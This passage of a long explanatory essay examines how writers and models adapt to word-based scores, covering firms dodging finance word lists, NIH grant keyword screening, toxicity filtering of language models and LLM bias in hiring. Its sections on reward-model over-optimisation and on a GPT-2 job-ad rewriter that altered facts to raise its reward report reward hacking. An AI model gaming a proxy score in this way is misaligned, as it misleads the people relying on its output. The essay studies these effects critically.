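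*Do Words Matter?* (Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, 2018) found a larger effect with a stronger contrast in wording. In the study, 413 medical students and junior doctors read one of two notes about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. The notes gave the same medical facts, but one used stigmatising language, such as calling him "narcotic dependent". On a scale of attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35, where higher numbers are more positive, readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.6 and readers of the neutral note averaged 25.6. The junior doctors also chose how to treat his pain. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher numbers mean stronger treatment, they averaged 5.56 after the stigmatising note and 6.22 after the neutral one.

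Neither study used a tone score, so both outcomes are independent of such scores. But the patients were fictional, and a doctor at a bedside has much more information than a note provides. The sickle cell notes also differed in many phrases at once, as did the masculine and feminine advertisements of 2011, so changing only one or two terms would presumably have less effect.

Harsh wording in a real medical note may reflect its author's attitude, which deleting the words would not change. Deleting them could still help the patient, because the next doctor would not pick up that attitude from the note. The case for rewriting is stronger here than in most hiring examples. A patient may be treated by someone who has read only the revised note, while an applicant attracted by a friendlier advertisement still has to work for the same employer.

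### Effects after the help stops

Most of these studies measured people while the intervention was still running or immediately afterwards.

| Study | Intervention | Main effect | Was the outcome independent of the tone score? | Evidence on lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2025 | Hiding toxic posts | Own posts 25–30% less toxic on two platforms; less time on Facebook and YouTube | No for posts, yes for time | Measured only with the filter on |
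| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2026 | Hiding toxic posts | More anxiety and depression | Yes | Symptoms still higher at twelve weeks |
| Katsaros and colleagues | Prompt before posting | 6.4% fewer offensive replies | No, apart from human checks of samples | Fewer flagged replies later, while prompts continued |
| Argyle and colleagues | Suggested rephrasings | Partners felt better understood | Yes | None after nearly three months |
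| *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* | Training one writer | Slightly more receptive replies; better opinion of the writer | No for replies, yes for opinions | Measured in a single reply |
| Yeomans | Recipe or live coaching | Higher receptiveness score | No | Grew with coaching, faded with the recipe |
| Kelly and Westerhoff | Different label for a patient | More blame and support for punishment with "abuser" | Yes | One judgement |
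| Goddu and colleagues | Stigmatising or neutral note | Worse attitudes and weaker pain treatment with the stigmatising note | Yes | One judgement |

The gun-law study is the only rewriting experiment that followed up with its participants months later. At that point, those whose chats had included the assistant were no more respectful of opponents than the rest. Argyle and colleagues point out that brief encounters of this kind rarely have lasting effects and that people would probably need repeated help.

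Over the six weeks of Twitter's experiment, 4.3% fewer users in the prompt group than in the control group wrote a second flagged reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Each further prompt added less, so the widening gap may not mean that a habit was forming. Among people who had written two flagged replies, those in the prompt group were about 4% less likely to write a third. Among people who had written four, the difference for a fifth was under 2%. People also became more likely to send a flagged reply unchanged as they saw more prompts. Katsaros and colleagues suggest varying the message so that users don't get used to it.

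A model that suggests new wording every time would avoid some of this fatigue, because the writer only has to accept. Current models would also write better suggestions than GPT-3 did. But if the help never stops, readers will come to expect it. "I can see you care a lot about this" is worth reading because the other person took the trouble to notice. Readers would learn much less from it if software added it every time, and the same is true of a gender-fair job title. In the gun-law chats, only one person in each pair had the assistant, and most people had probably never used one. A new experiment would be needed to find out how partners respond when both know that a model may have supplied the sympathy.

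## What happens to a score once writers know the list?

Writers have most reason to study a word list when money depends on it. Many investors use software that counts negative words in company reports, and companies want a high share price. Scientists need grants, and since 2025 American agencies have searched grants for words connected with diversity. In both cases, writers found out which words counted against them, and their goals differed from those of the people counting, which are the conditions for adversarial Goodhart.

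### Negative words in company reports

Loughran and McDonald published their finance word lists in 2011. The lists cover negative words, positive words, lawsuits ("claimant"), uncertainty ("approximate") and degrees of confidence ("must", "possibly"). They found that share prices responded less well to annual reports with more negative words. They also predicted that companies would probably "avoid negative language" if they knew readers were looking for negative words.

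Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies did so. To find out whose reports software was reading, they used download records from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where American companies file their annual and quarterly reports. The SEC logged every download from its website until 2017. The researchers counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders among large investors were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. A download doesn't prove that a program counted the words, but people could not have read that many reports.

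### Comparing companies before and after 2011

Cao and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in wording after 2011 at companies with many machine downloads to the change at companies with few. Simply comparing reports from before and after 2011 would be misleading, because the financial crisis had given companies a lot of bad news to report in the earlier years.

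In an invented example, negative words fall from 1.7% to 1.4% of the text at heavily downloaded companies, and from 1.7% to 1.5% at the others. The difference in differences is

(1.4 − 1.7) − (1.5 − 1.7) = −0.1

The 0.2-point fall at the other companies is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, for example because the economy recovered. Only the remaining 0.1 points can be a response to the list. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the list.

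The real analysis draws on 324,607 reports from 2004 to 2016 and leaves out those from 2011. Instead of two groups, it uses the number of machine downloads that each company's earlier reports had attracted:

share of negative words = β₁ × downloads × (1 if after 2011) + β₂ × downloads + other factors

The other factors include the year, company size, profits, and permanent differences between companies. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more the heavily downloaded companies cut negative words after 2011.

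With each standard deviation increase in machine downloads (roughly six times as many), the share of negative words from the finance list fell by a further 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points. The average share was 1.63%, so a 10,000-word report would lose about ten of its 163 negative words. The share of negative words from the older Harvard dictionary, which investors' software used less, did not fall in this way. In the later version of the analysis, that share was slightly higher where there were more machine downloads. Companies may have replaced words on the finance list with synonyms that only the Harvard dictionary counts as negative.

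The timing supports this explanation. Cao and colleagues compared the third of reports that machines downloaded most with the third they downloaded least. The gap between a report's two negative-word scores followed the same trend in both groups until 2011, and then the groups diverged. The date isn't exact, because a draft of the 2011 paper had been online since 2009, but few researchers cited it before publication.

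The evidence is fairly good that companies responded to the list itself, though downloads were not randomly assigned. Companies with many downloads tend to be large and might have recovered faster from the crisis, but a faster recovery should have reduced negative words of every kind in their reports, including those in the Harvard dictionary.

Among words that only the finance list treats as negative, use of "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" fell most in percentage terms. Use of the ten most avoided words fell by 10% to 35%. This part of the evidence is weaker because it covers all companies together. A restatement is a formal correction of published accounts, so the word will also become rarer if companies make fewer corrections. The main result held when the researchers checked whether actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives explained it.

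*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* reports that companies cut more of the listed words when they were about to raise a lot of outside money, and fewer in industries where lawsuits are common. Companies seeking money gain more from a pleasant report, while those at risk of lawsuits have more to lose from hiding a problem. The legal risk also limits how far wording can drift from the facts. A company can describe a factory closure gently, but leaving it out would risk a lawsuit.

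### From words to sentences

Simple synonyms are less useful against language models that take account of word order and context, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. A company can hide "sales declined" from a word list by writing "sales moved lower", but a model trained on financial text may still classify the phrase as negative.

Cao and colleagues used such a model to classify the sentences in which managers discuss the year's results. Because the SEC's public log had ended, they instead measured the stake in each company held by investment firms that had advertised jobs in artificial intelligence. After BERT's release, companies in which these firms held larger stakes reduced their share of negative sentences compared with other companies.

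This is less convincing than the 2011 result. The analysis covers 2016 to 2019 but omits 2018, which leaves only one year after BERT, and the companies may have been continuing a change that began with the word list. Still, it is evidence that using models that take account of context won't end the problem. Managers even seem to adjust their voices. In recordings of 43,462 earnings calls, a voice-analysis program rated managers as sounding more positive when their companies had more machine downloads, even after the researchers allowed for how good the earnings were.

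### Does the score still track share prices?

Cao and colleagues report that the finance list predicted returns less well after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to avoid its words. But Cao and colleagues also point out that patterns in share prices often weaken after researchers publish them. Once enough investors trade on a pattern, prices already reflect it, even if companies haven't changed their wording.

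The measured edits also look too small to have ruined the score. Half of all reports have between 119 and 198 negative words per 10,000, and the estimated cut is about ten, or 0.15 standard deviations. If the edits were unrelated to a company's prospects, noise of that size would weaken the score's correlation with share prices by only about 1%. The damage would be greater if companies in trouble edited the most, while an equal cut by every company would leave the ranking unchanged.

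In *The colour of finance words* (2022), García, Hu and Rohrer tested the list on 76,922 annual reports from 1996 to 2018. They compared each report's score with the change in share price over the four days around its release, which tests whether the score matched investors' reactions, not whether it could forecast prices. They reproduced the 2011 result for the original years. Over the longer period, an increase of one standard deviation in negative words was associated with a price only 0.06% lower, and more positive words were not associated with higher prices.

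The same list worked much better on earnings calls from 2016 to 2020, in which managers present their results and answer analysts' questions. On those calls, one standard deviation more negative words went with a fall of 0.50%. Managers on the calls could have known the list too, so familiarity with it can't fully explain why it failed on annual reports. García and colleagues suggest that investors have often heard the news before the annual report is filed, because companies often hold the call about a week earlier. It may also be harder to avoid particular words when answering questions than when editing a document.

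These figures make the finance list look weaker than it is, because they leave out listed words that García and colleagues' own method also selected. That method used share prices to identify which words accompanied good and bad news on calls. Only 30 negative words appeared on both lists. In annual reports, one standard deviation more of those words was associated with a share price about 0.21% lower. The finance list therefore still contains some information, but much of it comes from a small number of words.

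The price-based method sometimes gave different results from the list. It classed "confident" as negative and gave no clear result for "restructuring". Yet "restructuring" was among the words that companies cut most after 2011. Some managers may have been removing a word that mattered more to the software's score than to investors.

### Searching grants for words

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end "equity-related" grants as part of a campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Agencies used keyword searches to choose which grants to cancel. Higher Ed Dive reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) based its keyword list on a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, which accused the agency of politicising science. The list had hundreds of terms, including "biases", "hate speech", "clean energy" and "historically".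 The NSF told a court that it had chosen grants "using general criteria" and had not assessed them individually.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, named the words that led it to cancel some grants. It cancelled an $800,000 grant for research on discrimination and the health of older gay men because its title contained "structural racism". A programme to recruit and keep science students from underrepresented minorities lost about $256,000 over the phrase "workforce diversity". The NIH later reinstated both grants after court orders.

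The words in these examples were at least related to what the administration opposed, but other matches were probably accidental. *Welcome back, white males, science has missed you*, an opinion column in The Medical Republic, says that a study of meal times and fat metabolism was flagged because its text contained "trans" and "expression", and a study of mouse brain cells because it contained "diverse". The column is hostile to the policy and relies on a spreadsheet of cancelled grants, but one would expect such errors from a search that ignores context.

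The NIH also began screening grants that it intended to keep. Most of its grants last several years, and researchers need approval for each new year's money. An NIH employee told Government Executive (2026) that when a report contains "diverse perspectives", staff must either justify the word "diverse" or have the researcher use a synonym, such as "various perspectives". Both phrases describe the same people and research. The employee called the work "absurd" and a waste of scientists' time.

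### Which words disappeared

In a study published in The BMJ in December 2025, researchers at Harvard Medical School measured how often NIH grant abstracts used diversity-related words. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, they analysed the abstracts of 17,701 grants from 2024 and 2025. Their word list came from reports by the New York Times and the writers' organisation PEN America, and included "racism", "women" and "climate change". The rate of these words fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025.

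The sharpest fall came in November 2024, when the rate dropped to 5.42 per 1,000 words, about half of October's 11.11. That was before Trump took office, and long before the agencies began cancelling grants. Researchers could have reacted to the election, or to the Cruz report, whose keywords had been public since 9 October, according to *US keywords*, a website that collects such lists. But the Cruz report concerned the NSF, and NIH grants normally take many months from application to award. The grants awarded in November may have covered different subjects from those awarded in October. A fall of half in one month also doesn't fit easily with a fall of only a quarter over the whole period, unless October was unusually high or some of the words came back.

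A second analysis avoids the problem of different subjects by comparing 1,967 pairs of abstracts from the same grants in 2024 and 2025. Diversity-related words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. This is much better evidence that people were editing to pass the screen, because ordinary revision should not single out these words so strongly. Most of the diversity-related words may still have remained, since the figure only compares rates of deletion.

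The study's word list may differ from the one the NIH used. The study is also observational, so it can't establish who asked for the changes or why. Medthority (2025), drawing on Reuters, describes some researchers who had begun to censor themselves to improve their chances of a grant, and others who said NIH officials had told them to remove words.

Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official who advises a group opposed to the policy, compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of 777 renewed grants, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*. Titles normally stay the same from year to year. Some of the changes only corrected typos, but others removed very specific words. Berg started looking after a colleague mentioned a grant that the NIH renewed only after the team changed its title and abstract.

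### A list that officials deny

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya denies that the agency bans words. When an NIH employee said that staff had instructions to remove them, he replied, "That's against my orders. There is no banned word list." R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration* reports that a health department spokesperson called claims of such a list "unequivocally false". Bhattacharya says the aim is to fund rigorous research that can improve people's health, including that of minorities, and not politicised research that can't.

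The NIH does confirm, however, that it has a program that looks for terms "not aligned with agency priorities". In *Fact Check, Part 3*, a newsletter by NIH staff who oppose the policy, 27unihted says the agency requires "renegotiation" of grants containing such terms, and the set of terms keeps changing. The denial may be accurate in a narrow sense, since a word that triggers a review is not necessarily banned, but the difference is small for a researcher waiting for next year's money. Researchers who can't see the current list also have reason to avoid any word that might be on it.

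People who support the policy can also object to relabelling. Opponents of DEI have often accused universities of keeping the same programmes under new names. If "various perspectives" passes where "diverse perspectives" fails, the screen doesn't stop the work they object to, and they have reason to distrust the new abstract as an evasion. Critics of the policy have reason to distrust it too, because it replaces an honest description with a vaguer one.

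Some words are harder to replace than "diverse". Arghavan Salles, a surgeon at Stanford who studies sexual harassment and gender equity, says in the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026) that she can no longer describe her research accurately because words such as "gender" would trigger the NIH's screen. Removing these words would also affect other scientists, who use the NIH's public database of abstracts to see who is studying what.

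### Relabelled, cancelled and altered research

An agency can keep using a word list to decide who gets money after the list has stopped measuring anything. Suppose an agency searches 100 grants for research on health differences between social groups. Thirty are about this, and 27 of those contain a listed word. Of the other 70, seven contain one by accident. The search flags 34 grants, of which 27, or 79%, are relevant.

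Then the list leaks, and researchers who study group differences remove the words from 24 of their 27 abstracts. Only one of the seven other researchers edits an abstract. The search now flags nine grants, of which three (33%) are for research on group differences, compared with the 30% expected if grants were chosen at random. If the agency still cancels every flagged grant, nine teams lose their funding with almost no justification, even by the agency's own standards.

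Nobody has measured the real screen's accuracy in this way, but its effects were large. CalMatters reports that agencies cancelled more than a thousand grants at the University of California, worth nearly $2 billion, and admitted using keywords to look for them. The NIH ended roughly 2,200 grants nationwide, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*. Ginexi told a House committee in *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026) that 383 clinical trials had lost grant funding by late 2025, directly affecting more than 74,000 patients. Agencies also cancelled grants for other reasons, so these totals overstate the effect of the word searches.

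Rewording an abstract can save a grant before the agency cancels it, but it can't restore a year of measurements missed after a cancellation. Ann Cohen, who works on Alzheimer's disease at the University of Pittsburgh, says that losing a grant forced her team to cancel participants' appointments immediately and withhold results it had promised them. Cohen and Salles spoke in support of a class action that researchers filed against the NIH in September 2026.

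There is less evidence that surviving studies changed their subject. R&D World cites a report in Science that health department staff have asked for substantive changes to studies already under way. They recommended that one study of depression add genetic influences in its fourth year. An NIH employee also told R&D World of requests to change a study's outcome after three years. These are individual cases, and the BMJ study can't add to them, because a team that deletes "disparities" may have dropped the topic or only the word. Its researchers suggest that future studies compare meanings as well as words. Comparing the data that teams collect would be better still.

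Lawsuits have since revealed more about how agencies used the lists. In the University of California case, five agencies admitted that they chose to cancel grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express" viewpoints the administration disliked, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*. In May 2026 a federal appeals court held that the diversity-related cancellations probably violated the First Amendment's free-speech protections, though it lifted part of the order that had blocked the cuts. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which leaves that ruling in place. The case continues, and the Justice Department argues that the First Amendment does not apply to grants that researchers win in competition, according to Law360's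 *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*.

Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT as well as keywords to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave it descriptions of the projects and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI, telling it to begin with yes or no and explain in under 120 characters. Changing "diverse" to "various" would probably help less against ChatGPT than against a word search. The phrase "at all" is also so broad that a project could be flagged however carefully its author chose the words. A federal court has since declared the mass cancellation of those grants unlawful.

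## What happens when language models are trained and graded on such scores?

A language model in training learns whatever wording improves its score, even if nobody can identify that wording, whereas managers and scientists had to find out which words counted against them. The best-documented case is the effort to make models less toxic, in which researchers have relied heavily on Perspective.

### Lowering the toxicity score

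In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models the beginnings of about 100,000 sentences from the web and scored the continuations with Perspective. Each model continued each beginning 25 times. Even when the beginning was harmless, at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more in roughly half of cases.

The researchers then tried several remedies on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The simplest was to set the probability of every word on a public list of swear words and slurs to zero, so that the model could never write one. This reduced the share of harmless beginnings that led to at least one toxic continuation only from 48% to 43%, presumably because a model can be offensive without using any listed word. More training on non-toxic web text reduced the share to 23%. Steering, in which a small classifier pushes the model's internal calculations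 away from toxic text as it writes, reduced it to 17%. That figure makes steering look better than it is, because steering was so slow that the researchers allowed it only ten tries per beginning, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text.

Perspective was also less accurate on machine-written text. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

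A year later, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind got the score close to zero in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They filtered the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by removing every document that Perspective scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. To filter the output, they had the model write up to four continuations and used the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Finally, they added steering.

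| Model | At least one toxic continuation, toxic beginnings | At least one toxic continuation, harmless beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% |

To check these results, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. Their average ratings fell along with Perspective's, so the models had become less toxic. But the raters disagreed with many of the remaining high scores, and they disagreed more often as the researchers strengthened or combined the methods. After the strongest treatments, most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

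Simple arithmetic can explain this. Suppose 100 of a model's texts score above 0.75, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. A treatment that prevents 95% of the toxic texts and half of the harmless ones leaves 4 toxic and 10 harmless. The number of high scores drops from 100 to 14, mostly because the model produces fewer toxic texts. But if the developers keep going until no high scores remain, 10 of the last 14 texts they eliminate will be harmless.

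### What the models lost

A common measure of a language model is its loss, which is low if the model gives high probability to the words people wrote. Welbl and colleagues found that the strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of an untreated model a third of the size. Human raters found the model's text almost as grammatical and coherent as before, so a reader of a few samples would hardly have noticed the difference.

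Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The untreated model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well (a loss of 3.41 for both), but after filtering it did worse on the sentences about women. The researchers also compared Wikipedia texts about four ethnic groups. The untreated model predicted the texts about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering increased the loss most on those texts. Filtering also hurt predictions of tweets in African American English more than predictions of tweets in white-aligned English.

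Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 with four methods. They measured perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is spread across. On harmless tweets, steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". One method had an adjustable strength. With it switched off, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

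Part of the general increase came from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets, but that doesn't explain why the increase was larger for some groups' language. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. Minority dialects and identity terms occurred too often in comments that people had marked as toxic, as they did in the toxicity classifiers' training data, so the methods moved the model away from those dialects and terms as well as from abuse. Paid raters compared continuations of 100 tweets and found that when a tweet was in African American English, all the treated models were more likely to change the subject.

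The loss can also hide this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter which accepts at least a share ε of texts can raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by no more than

−ln(ε) ÷ n

where n is the number of tokens in the document. With ε = 0.01 and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.046. A filter could thus reject nearly every text about female actors and still leave the loss almost unchanged. A large gap between groups is a sign of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

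A treated model can also look biased when it isn't. The researchers gave the model with the strictest training filter the beginnings of tweets. Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the beginnings in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. People who rated 100 continuations in each dialect found no clear difference. That sample is small, but it suggests the gap came at least partly from Perspective's errors.

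### One tool at every stage

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data. Others used its scores to label new datasets, trained classifiers or models on those labels, and then graded the results with Perspective, a practice the review calls circular evaluation.

For example, suppose Perspective wrongly flags many harmless stories about gay couples. A developer who uses it to filter training data would remove those stories, and the finished model would rarely write about gay couples. Perspective would then give this model a better score than one that writes about them normally, because it scores only the text it receives, and leaving a subject out doesn't lower the score.

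A second tool helps only if its errors differ from the first's. Welbl and colleagues filtered the output with a separate classifier, but they trained it on Civil Comments, a public collection of labelled comments from researchers at Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, so the classifier may well have shared some of Perspective's mistakes.

Researchers were still using the 2020 test in the year of Perspective's closure. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, for instance, used it to test a new method on GPT-2 and a small Google model. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used it to repeat an earlier experiment with a method called DExperts. This method combines the model with two copies that have had extra training, one on toxic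 comments and one on non-toxic comments. The probability of each next word is proportional to

P(model) × (P(non-toxic copy) ÷ P(toxic copy))^α

where α sets the strength. They used α = 1.5, so if the toxic copy thinks a word is four times as likely as the non-toxic copy does, its weight falls by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8.

Without DExperts, about 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of harmless beginnings scored above 0.5. With it, none did, which the researchers report as a safety rate of 100%. When they used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements that avoid slurs and sound polite, the rate fell only to 98.5%, which they consider a sign of brittleness. The true rate could be much lower, because both copies learned from Jigsaw's comments and Jigsaw's tool graded the result. Such classifiers often miss politely worded hate, so a score below 0.5 is weak evidence that a continuation was harmless.

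### A rising proxy and a falling true score

In the DeepMind experiments, people's toxicity ratings mostly improved along with the score, but stronger optimisation can reverse this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has the best-known measurements of what happens when language models are optimised for an imperfect score. Developers often train a model with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. To avoid the expense of human judges, the researchers used one fixed "gold" reward model in their place. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models to score well on the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

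The usual formula for the gold score, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it, is

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score since the start of training. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. The distance d measures how far training has moved the language model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. To calculate the divergence, one takes texts from the trained model, divides each text's probability under the trained model by its probability under the original, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios.

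With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score develops as follows:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |

The peak is where the slope, α − β − β × ln d, equals zero. Here ln d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. In a 200-word answer, a divergence of 20 makes each word on average only about 10% more likely than before, so fairly small changes in word choice are enough to reach the peak. By d = 12.2 the model is no better than when it started. A developer who watches only the proxy would see it rise throughout and have no reason to stop at 4.5.

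Because the gold model is also a model, the experiment measures how far one model's scores drift from another's. People might notice a problem before or after it shows in the gold model's scores. The rise and fall of the curve matters more than its exact shape. The 2024 study found a similar curve in models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted its results well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d.

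Answer length seems to be part of the problem. In the 2024 experiments, smaller models and models kept close to the original during training relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing one known shortcut, such as a word everyone has learned to add, may only lead the training to another.

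### Rewriting advertisements for a matching program

In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) applied the toxicity researchers' approach to job advertisements, but with a reward closer to the outcome than a word count. Their system, AutoRefine, is built on GPT-2, and its reward depends on which candidates a matching program picks for the rewritten advertisement. The program turns the advertisement and each candidate's profile into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the candidates by similarity to the advertisement. The diversity score measures how far the top candidates' mix of genders and locations is from a target. Zero is a perfect match, and more negative scores are worse.

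GPT-2 first learned to write job descriptions. A second model then learned to predict the reward V that each possible next word would lead to, and the system multiplied each word's original probability by e^(βV). A larger β gives the reward more influence over the wording.

On advertisements from the technology site Hacker News, the diversity score improved by 14%, from −23.48 to −20.17. This is weak evidence of fairer matching. The profiles did not state a gender and the researchers assigned one at random, so any link between wording and gender was a coincidence. A GPT-2 rewrite with no diversity training improved the score by 7%. The 14% also comes from the best of seven values of β, and the other six gave 5% to 10%.

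The team also used data on 5,745 advertisements and a million candidates from Workable, a real hiring platform. On this data, the diversity score got slightly worse, from −20.96 to −22.67. They also measured the impact ratio used in New York City's rules on hiring software, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If 3 of 20 women and 6 of 30 men in the pool reach the top ten, their rates are 15% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

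| Data | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable | 0.618 | 0.668 | 0.634 | 0.587 | worse |
| Online biographies | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.97 | better |

Korkmaz and colleagues report the women's higher ratio on Workable as an improvement, with a p-value of 0.069. But women and men were almost level before the rewriting, and afterwards the gap was five times as large, in women's favour. On the online biographies, the diversity score improved slightly while women's already lower ratio fell further. A third measure, which counted only candidates from the right profession, became more equal in four of five occupations. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of fairness measure, even though all three came from the same simulated matching.

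Some rewrites also changed the facts. In the published examples, the employer NVIDIA became MIT, a job's location changed from Princeton to Paris, and "cells and molecules" became "databases and documents". One internship advertisement said the stipend wouldn't cover travel costs, but the rewrite said it would. Nothing in the reward prevented such changes. The team says errors were relatively rare in 400 test advertisements but did not count them systematically, and it expects a recruiter to check each rewrite. A current model would make fewer such errors than GPT-2, but it could still learn to change facts if that improved the match, since a job in Paris may well attract a different mix of candidates from one in Princeton.

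### When a model reads the advertisement

Gender-coded words in job advertisements seem to have little effect on readers, at least on average, but they can have a stronger effect on the models that now help match candidates with jobs. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They used 40 invented advertisements, half with masculine-coded words from the 2011 research and half with feminine-coded ones. Gender was the only information the models had about the candidate.

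Women averaged 6.72 for the masculine-coded advertisements and 7.53 for the feminine-coded ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. The job titles also differed, but the effect on women's ratings remained when the models saw only the descriptions and disappeared when they saw only the titles. The researchers tested women and men separately but did not test whether the two effects differed, so the evidence that wording affects women's ratings is stronger than the evidence that it affects only women's ratings.

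Feminine-coded wording also did not make the ratings equal. Women's ratings were 0.13 points below men's with masculine-coded words and 0.42 points above them with feminine-coded words. An employer who wanted the model to treat both sexes alike would have to mix the two kinds of wording, and the right mix could differ for every model.

A second experiment varied how inclusive the wording was. One version of each advertisement welcomed underrepresented candidates, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which earlier research had linked to exclusionary hiring at elite firms.

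| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drop for non-white candidates as a penalty. The four groups were fairly close together with the "cultural fit" phrases, and only one of the six models, Mistral, clearly favoured white candidates with those phrases. The inclusive version created larger differences, in favour of non-white candidates. There was no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the change came from each kind of wording.

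The researchers expect their bare profiles to have exaggerated the effects, because a real candidate's profile would give a model much more information. They suggest that employers first count the coded words in an advertisement and then test the model with candidates who differ only in demographic group. The second step is much more useful because it measures how the model responds to the advertisement. If the test finds a problem, withholding gender and race from the model is a more direct remedy than rewording, though names and career histories can still reveal them.

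*Who Gets the Callback?* used 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each one, the researchers asked six open models which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". Then they reversed the order of the two names.

| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% |
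| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Ministral appears to discriminate heavily against either women or men depending on the order of the names, and no rewriting of the advertisement could correct that. Llama 3.1 was stable, so the researchers used it to study wording. The words in an advertisement explained about half of the variation in how likely Llama was to choose the woman, although this includes the effect of the occupations the words describe. A one-standard-deviation increase in LIWC's communication words was associated with a 1.2 percentage point rise in that probability, and the same increase in LIWC's power words with a 0.6 point fall.

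Across 1,594 words, a word's effect on how often Llama 3.1 chose women was only weakly correlated (about 0.16) with its link to a larger share of women among real applicants. An employer who reworded an advertisement until the model chose more women might therefore do little to make women want the job. Where a model selects the candidates a recruiter sees, wording can affect hiring even if no applicant reacts to it, but which words have this effect depends on the particular model.

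### Model judges and written principles

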